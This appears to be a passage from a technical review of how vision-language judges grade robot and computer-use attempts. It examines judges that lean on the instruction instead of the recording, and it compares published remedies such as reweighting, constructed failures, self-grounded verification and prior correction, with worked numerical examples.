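- The model reached 45.4% without closer inspection or checking.
- It reached 52.3% when it could select moments in the video and zoom in.
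- It reached 57.9% when it also checked its list of events in a separate context.

Of the robot experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the model's use of the video. But the simplest version still received the video, so the comparison measures how carefully the model examined it and does not show that the simplest version relied on the instruction.

The team had 2,574 demonstrations and 3,092 policy recordings for a real robot that fastened three screws to a washing machine. Training on the demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 58.0%. Adding all the policy recordings lowered it to 50.5%, while adding only the chunks that ARS selected raised it to 72.0%. When ARS also had three example images to clarify the task, the success rate reached 81.5%. Each result comes from one training run and 200 trials. A filter that ignored the recordings would not have prevented the drop to 50.5%.

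### The same reward for reading a caption

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how useful text was. The VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about labelled points on a plot, and a program, not a reward judge, compared its answers with the correct ones. A typical question asked for the *x*-coordinate of the point with the smallest *y*-coordinate, so the model had to find the point before reading its position.

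The team trained the model with GRPO on plots of 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots of 20. In one training condition, the model received the plot. In another, it also received a caption written by a larger model that had not seen the question. The captions alone were enough to answer 58% of the questions about 8-point plots and 45% of those about 12-point plots. A third condition replaced every training plot with a grey rectangle. The table shows test results after 30 training steps, averaged over three runs, with only the plot as input.

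| Training input | Change in test accuracy, from 0.425 |
|---|---|
| Plot | +0.323 |
| Plot and caption | +0.120 |
| Grey rectangle | −0.030 |

By the end of training, the model trained with captions was earning 97% to 99% of the available reward for correct answers, about as much as the models trained on plots alone. But its skill at finding points improved little more than a third as much. Supplying captions during the test raised its accuracy only to between 0.610 and 0.655, below the other models' 0.730 to 0.760, so the lack of captions in the original test does not explain the gap.

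This experiment isolates the effect of having an answer in the text, because the plots, questions, reward and amount of training were the same. The effect appeared in the model being trained, and the reward was correct throughout. The result applies most directly to training a judge. If a developer rewards a VLM for correct verdicts on data where the instruction predicts the outcome, the VLM can earn much of the reward without learning to check the recording.

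In the same study, Ye and colleagues trained models on a set of geometry problems with grey rectangles instead of diagrams, then measured their improvement with the real diagrams restored. The 3B model still got 52% of the usual improvement, and the 7B model got 78%. A higher score on a visual test is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from the images.

A similar experiment could isolate how an instruction-driven judge affects a robot policy. In a simulator that records the true outcomes, a developer could train one policy with the instruction-only judge from the previous section and another with the recording-only judge. Both judges are right 80% of the time at the original success rates. Within each task, *H* − *F* is 0 for the instruction-only judge and 0.6 for the recording-only judge, so with GRPO only the second policy should improve. None of the robot experiments described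 here includes that comparison.

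## What makes a judge use the recording, and does the gain last?

A developer whose judge answers from the instruction can retrain it, change how it examines each recording, or correct its scores afterwards. If accuracy then rises, the judge may be using the recording more, but it may also have become stricter or learned to recognise failures its developers constructed.

### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot settle

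Li and colleagues, whose preference reward models hardly needed the images, devised a way of training that reduces the influence of text cues. They train two copies of a model together on the same preference pairs. The full copy receives the image, and its text-only twin does not. Each pair then gets a weight:

weight = *L*(text) / (*L*(full) + *L*(text))

Each *L* is that copy's loss on the pair, the negative log of the probability it gives the annotator's choice. Training multiplies the full copy's loss by the weight, so a pair counts for more if the twin gets it wrong. The developer discards the twin after training, so the finished judge needs no extra compute to run.

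Suppose the preferred answer in one pair is clearly better written. The twin gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and the full copy gives it 0.80, so the losses are 0.05 and 0.22 and the weight is 0.19. In another pair, the worse answer reads better, and only the image shows that it is wrong. The twin gives the preferred answer 0.20 and the full copy gives it 0.60, so the losses are 1.61 and 0.51 and the weight is 0.76. The weights raise the second pair's contribution to the total loss from 2.3 times the first pair's to 9.3 times.

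The weight is 0.5 whenever the full copy and its twin have equal losses. If the full copy relies entirely on text, its losses match the twin's, so every pair gets a weight of 0.5. The method can therefore strengthen a model's existing use of images, but it cannot get a model that ignores images to start using them.

Reweighting raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% on data sets the model had not trained on, but lowered accuracy on the model's own data set from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models also gained on unfamiliar data, by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points with 4 billion. Shortcut-Failure Degradation, the earlier measure of how much a model's performance drops when text cues are misleading, fell in all six combinations of training and test set.

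This is a better result than many methods achieved on VQA-CP. A model that had only reversed its text cues would have lost much more accuracy on its own data set. The formula also has no strength setting, which removes one way of fitting the method to the test set. But the data sets differ in more than their text cues, so the 10.4 points may not all come from better use of the image.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each question, with GPT-4o scoring the chosen answers. On one benchmark, answers scored 73.3 without any selection, 69.6 when the ordinary model trained on POVID chose them, and 73.8 when the reweighted model did. Reweighting helped in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark, although this evidence depends on GPT-4o's scoring.

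The experiments did not include robots. For a success detector, the text-only twin would learn how often each task succeeds. If 90% of attempts at the apple task succeed, its loss would be 0.11 on a success and 2.30 on a failure, so failures would gain weight once the full copy began to recognise them. But the training data must include failures for this to work, and most robot datasets have few.

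### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues made the missing failure examples for RoboReward from successful recordings, in two ways. *Relabelling* pairs the same recording with a different instruction. One model describes the video, a language model proposes instructions that the video would not satisfy, and a final check rejects doubtful ones. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be relabelled with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf or to clean the pot. *Clipping* keeps the original instruction but ends the video early.

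Of these changes, only clipping directly targets the error of answering from the instruction. It makes the same instruction need different grades for different recordings, which penalises a judge that ignores the recording. Relabelling corrects the error of ignoring the instruction, because the same video now needs different grades under different instructions.

The team trained the 4B version of RoboReward with and without these examples. The table gives the average error on RoboReward's scale of 1 to 5. RoboArena consists of real policy attempts graded by people, and all three versions trained on other RoboArena attempts.

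| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped videos or relabelled instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on the constructed failures greatly reduced error on the whole benchmark but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. Lee and colleagues conclude that constructed failures teach the model about a wider range of robots and scenes. This is plausible because RoboArena uses only one type of robot. But the rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same process as those in the training data, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that process. Telling these explanations apart would require natural failures on other robots.

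In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) paired each successful recording with an existing instruction from another task in the same category, such as "lift the blue block" for a video of a robot lifting a red one. They fine-tuned a 3B VLM on these pairs, then trained small classifiers on its internal layers and combined their votes with the model's own answer. On simulated recordings like those in training, the detector was right 90.6% of the time with one camera, compared with 57.6% for GPT-4o.

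The detector also caught 89% of failures in a test based on AHA, a collection of simulated robot errors. Grislain and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to spot wrong instructions also teaches a model to spot dropped objects and missed grasps. But all 400 attempts in the test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

Their results on real robots suggest that strictness may explain part of the 89%. Half of the pairs of instruction and recording in that test were matched and half were mismatched. The detector, trained only in simulation and using one camera, accepted 29% of the matched pairs. Its accuracy was 55.8%, which implies that it rejected 83% of the mismatched pairs. It therefore rejected most unfamiliar recordings, whether or not they matched the instruction. Retraining the small classifiers on real recordings raised accuracy to 71.0%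 with one camera and 74.3% with two. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger general-purpose model, reached 75.4% with two cameras and no training on the task.

The simulation-trained version of I-FailSense, which Navasardyan and colleagues list as FailSense-Calvin-3B, scored at chance on FailBench. Neither it nor RoboReward-8B beat its base model. Matching a video to an instruction is evidently different from checking whether the robot finished. Every recording in I-FailSense's training data shows a robot completing some task, so the detector never had to learn what an unsuccessful grasp looks like.

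Song and colleagues applied relabelling to computer use. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful attempt and asked it to write an instruction that was plausible for the same screen but did not match what happened, and to name the step where the mismatch became clear. They then trained a judge, ExeVRM, on these examples together with real attempts by 30 agents. The table compares its accuracy with that of its base model and Seed-2.0 Pro, a general-purpose model from ByteDance.

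| Test set | Source of the failures | Base model | ExeVRM-8B | Seed-2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, agents | Real failed attempts | 71.4% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Ubuntu, people | Mismatched instructions | 69.0% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| Mac and Windows | Mismatched instructions | 66.5% | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| Android | Mismatched instructions | 64.5% | 83.5% | 78.0% |

ExeVRM beat Seed-2.0 Pro on all three sets with constructed failures but not on the set with real ones. It still improved on its base model by 11 points on the real failures, so training helped there too. ExeVRM scored 81.5% overall when trained at 360p and 84.7% at 720p, a difference that a judge reading only the instruction could not produce. It is less clear how much of the larger gain on constructed failures comes from the screenshots.

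### Why constructed failures need a blind baseline

A constructed failure can introduce the same kind of shortcut it is meant to remove. If people wrote the matching instructions and GPT-5.2 wrote the mismatched ones, a judge can learn to recognise GPT-5.2's style. Suppose a wording feature appears in 60% of the mismatched instructions and 10% of the matching ones. A classifier that rejects every instruction with this feature would have a balanced accuracy of (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75 without seeing a recording. Training on those pairs would reward the judge for reading the text more closely, whatever the recording shows.

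Swapping existing instructions avoids the difference in style but can make some instructions correct more often than others. Suppose a category has 150 videos of a robot turning a block left and 50 of it turning one right, and each video appears once with its own instruction and once with the other. "Turn left" is then correct in 150 of its 200 pairs, and "turn right" is wrong in 150 of its 200. A text-only classifier that accepts "left" and rejects "right" is correct for 75% of the pairs. This effect should be small in I-FailSense's simulated data, which has about 150 demonstrations of every task, but a less balanced collection would need a correction.

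Before training on constructed failures, a developer should therefore run the instruction-only check recommended earlier for counterfactual pairs. The check can detect differences in wording when run on unseen instructions, and the frequency leak when run on familiar ones. If a language model must write the mismatches, it can also rewrite the original instructions in the same style. Lee and colleagues already use a language model to correct spelling and grammar in the originals, which may remove some of the difference in style.

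A judge trained on clipped videos as examples of failure may learn to treat a short video or an arm stopped in mid-air as a sign of failure. Testing it separately on full-length recordings of real failures, in which the arm returns to rest but the apple is still on the table, would show whether it learned more than those cues.

### Stating the criteria before judging

A judge can also improve without training. In *self-grounded verification*, which Andrade and colleagues propose to counter agreement bias, the judge answers two prompts. In the first, it sees the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good attempt would involve. In the second, it sees the whole attempt along with its first answer and gives a verdict. If the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the first answer might mention sorting by price and completing the checkout. An agent that only adds the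 first search result to the cart would clearly fail to meet those criteria.

This can help even a judge that relies too much on its expectations, because the expectations serve as criteria and not as evidence. "The apple should be inside the bowl after the gripper lets go" gives the judge a condition to check against the recording. But "Robots usually manage this task" makes the judge more likely to report success whatever the recording shows. In the earlier equation, useful criteria increase *b*, the weight on the recording, while a guess about the success rate adds to the influence of the prior. Writing the criteria before seeing the attempt also prevents the judge from adjusting them to excuse what the agent did.

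The method increased the share of failures detected by all 14 judges tested, by 8 to 25 percentage points. The table shows four of the judges before and after, with d′ and *c* calculated from the published rates as in the earlier section on leniency.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 66% → 49% | 1.34 → 1.31 | −1.08 → −0.63 |
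| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% | 1.50 → 1.79 | −1.00 → −0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% | 1.68 → 1.88 | −0.71 → −0.23 |
| GPT-5, maximum reasoning | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% | 1.85 → 2.16 | −0.15 → +0.05 |

For Flash-Lite, the whole improvement comes from a stricter threshold. The other three judges also became somewhat better at distinguishing successes from failures (a higher d′), but the threshold still accounts for most of the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that judge's threshold had moved by the same amount with d′ unchanged, its acceptance rate would have fallen to 27% for failures and 86% for successes. The method therefore mainly makes judges less lenient, and improves their use of the evidence to a smaller degree.

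The criteria seem to work best when they are specific to the task. On web tasks, a judge using the benchmark's human-written rubrics detected 53% of failures and accepted 83% of successes, compared with 71% and 84% when it used self-grounded verification. Criteria from a weaker model also helped a stronger one, which suggests that writing good criteria is easier than applying them.

The gains carried over to agents that received the judge's feedback while they worked. A web agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with self-grounded verification. On desktop tasks, the corresponding rates were 22%, 24% and 27%. In the simulated wrench-hanging task, where the ordinary judge had made the policy worse, self-grounded verification raised the success rate from 24% to 32%, though again with few attempts.

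These tests use real successes and failures, so they are stronger evidence than tests with constructed mismatches, but they do not show how much the judge relies on the instruction. To check that directly, one could run both prompts with screenshots from another attempt and see whether the judge still reports that the agent met its criteria.

### Tuning the instruction on demonstrations

Demo2Reward, from Gumbsch and colleagues, also supplies better criteria, but it tests them on a few labelled demonstrations before training a robot. The method cuts each demonstration at every time step, so one recording yields many clips that stop before success and some that include it. A second VLM receives examples of the judge's errors and proposes a new wording of the instruction. The method keeps the new wording if it improves the judge's verdicts, and repeats this process for 100 steps.

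All the clips for a task share one instruction, so a new wording can improve the verdicts only by changing how the judge interprets the recording. Sharing the instruction avoids the text shortcuts in relabelled data. However, all the clips come from successful demonstrations, so the judge practises on unfinished attempts but not on failures such as dropped apples. It could also learn to associate longer clips with success.

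Gumbsch and colleagues mainly want to prevent false successes, so they maximise

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

A perfect judge scores 1.01. A judge that always answers "no" scores 1.00, and one that accepts every success but also 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.99. The search can therefore rank a useless judge above a very good one. The team found that the search rarely recovered once it reached an instruction that made the judge always answer "no". They now run the search several times, with different starting points and different VLMs proposing the changes, and keep the best result.

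They report that, in simulation, the tuned instructions led to better policies than other VLM rewards did, and that a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot with no hand-written reward. Because the tuning is specific to one task, each new task needs new demonstrations and another search.

### Examining the recording more closely

Better criteria don't help if the judge cannot see whether the attempt met them. ARS, the progress method from Hu and colleagues, makes a VLM collect evidence before it assigns any progress:

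1. One agent inspects the video and proposes a timeline of events. It can choose which part to view, how many frames to sample, and where to zoom in.
2. The program checks that the timeline covers the whole video and that each event cites frames from its full duration.
3. Another agent, which may use the same VLM, starts with a fresh context. It must look at new evidence from before, during and after each event before confirming it.
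4. If this agent changes an event, the program cancels the confirmation and requires another check.
5. The agent then draws a progress curve from the confirmed events. The curve can fall, for example when the robot drops the apple.

The fresh context appears to matter. In the policy experiment described earlier, checking the timeline in a separate context raised the success rate from 52.3% to 57.9%. Checking in the same context gave a rate of 51.8%, even though the model processed more than twice as much input as it did without checking. This may be because a model tends to accept its own earlier reasoning when it can still see it, much as the judges in JUPE accepted wrong answers with plausible explanations.

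ARS can also audit another judge. When it reviewed and revised Robometer's scores, their false progress suppression rose from 0.240 to 0.915. But ARS scored 0.918 without Robometer, so the audit mostly replaced Robometer's scores with ARS's own.

Much of the result on this test comes from the VLM itself. The same 27B model reached a suppression of 0.900 with a single prompt, while ARS with a 4B model reached only 0.625. However, the single prompt tracked progress under the correct instruction much less well, with a value-order correlation of 0.637 compared with 0.995 for ARS. The benchmark varies only the instruction, so it does not test whether ARS detects a dropped apple. The policy results are better evidence of that, because nearly half of the attempts that ARS filtered were failures. ARS still missed some outcomes, since giving it information about which attempts had succeeded improved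 the policy further.

For this inspection, ARS made about 25 model calls and processed nearly a million input tokens per attempt, so it suits filtering stored data better than giving rewards during training.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested a form of inspection that takes less compute. Gemini 3 Flash first sees four frames and the instruction, and draws a box around the area that should show the outcome. It then judges the cropped video with the usual prompt. Mean balanced accuracy on FailBench rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, but some of these changes are probably random, since Gemini's verdicts can differ between identical runs.

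The gain was largest where the camera covered a wide area and the important object was small. On one simulated source, balanced accuracy rose from 0.693 to 0.800. On contact-rich assembly, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591, and on bin-to-bin picking it fell from 0.918 to 0.873. Cropping makes small details larger, so it mainly addresses misperception. A judge that answers from the instruction would give the same verdict on the cropped video. Cropping could even make the problem worse if the model draws the box around the bowl, where it expects the apple, and leaves out the part of the table where the apple landed.

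### Subtracting what the instruction contributes

If a model reports probabilities, a developer can try to remove the prior directly:

corrected score = log P(yes | recording, instruction) − log P(yes | instruction)

The idea comes from matching images with captions. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a caption by how probable a model found it given the image. A common phrase can score well even if it describes the image badly, so they divided the score by the caption's probability without the image (the language prior), which they estimated by giving the model images of random noise. A strength setting controls how much of the prior to remove, because removing all of it is best only when the test data no longer favour common captions.

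For a success detector, subtracting log probabilities does not fully remove the prior. Suppose a calibrated judge assigns a prior success probability of 80% to apple attempts and 20% to needle attempts. It then receives one recording of each, with equally strong evidence of success (a likelihood ratio of 25). Its probabilities become 0.990 for the apple and 0.862 for the needle, so the corrected scores are log(0.990/0.8) = 0.21 and log(0.862/0.2) = 1.46. The needle gets a much higher score for equal evidence because a probability that starts at 0.8 has little room to rise.

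Subtracting log odds avoids this. The apple's odds rise from 4 to 100 and the needle's from 0.25 to 6.25. Both grow 25-fold, so both corrected scores are log 25 = 3.22. In the earlier equation, a blank recording should leave only *c* + *a* × log prior odds. Subtracting that leaves *b* × log likelihood ratio, so the correction removes general leniency as well as the influence of the instruction.

The correction subtracts the same number from every score under one instruction, so it cannot change how attempts at that instruction rank, and GRPO already cancels that number. The correction helps when a developer applies one threshold to many tasks or compares scores between tasks. It cannot help a judge that ignores the recording, because if *b* is near zero, every corrected score is near zero too.

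The main practical difficulty is measuring P(yes | instruction), because black frames can mislead here, as in a blind baseline. If a judge gives every instruction a probability of 0.01 with black frames, the correction adds 4.6 to every log odds score and does not change the difference between apples and needles. Noise images may have the same problem. Recordings of unrelated tasks do not measure the prior either, because a good judge should reject them.

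A developer could instead average the judge's log odds over real attempts at the same task, with equal numbers of successes and failures. This uses ordinary input but requires labelled attempts for every instruction. If several of these estimates agree, the correction is probably safe for that instruction. If they disagree, the correction could add a new error, and a separate threshold for the task would be better.

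### When a judge becomes too strict

A judge that has learned to rely less on the instruction may start to reject real successes. With self-grounded verification, 13 of the 14 judges accepted fewer successes. Some of these rejections were wrong, but Andrade and colleagues trace others to lenient reference labels. For example, the benchmark's script passes an agent that buys the first search result if it happens to be the cheapest, while the stricter judge rejects the run because the agent never compared prices.

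A wrong rejection does little harm if the agent can continue. When the judge supervised a web agent during its work, it wrongly rejected a good attempt in 7.4% of tasks. The agent still succeeded in most of these (6.6% of all tasks) and failed in the rest (0.8%), often because the objection made it check its work again. If the same verdict were used as a reward, a successful attempt would get no credit. This matters most early in training, when successes are rare. If 20 of a robot's first 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge accepts 29% of successes, as the simulation-trained I-FailSense did on real recordings, only about 6 of the 20 earn a reward.

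Some strictness does more good than harm. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-grounded verification raised *H* − *F*, the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, from 0.49 to 0.64. For I-FailSense on real recordings with one camera, *H* − *F* was only about 0.12, even though it rejected mismatched pairs at a high rate.

Reports of a remedy should therefore give both *H* and *F* before and after the change, separately for tasks that the original judge tended to accept without evidence and tasks that it tended to reject. If the new judge rejects many successful apple attempts but few successful needle attempts, even though the outcome is equally visible in both, the instruction still affects its verdict, but in the opposite direction.
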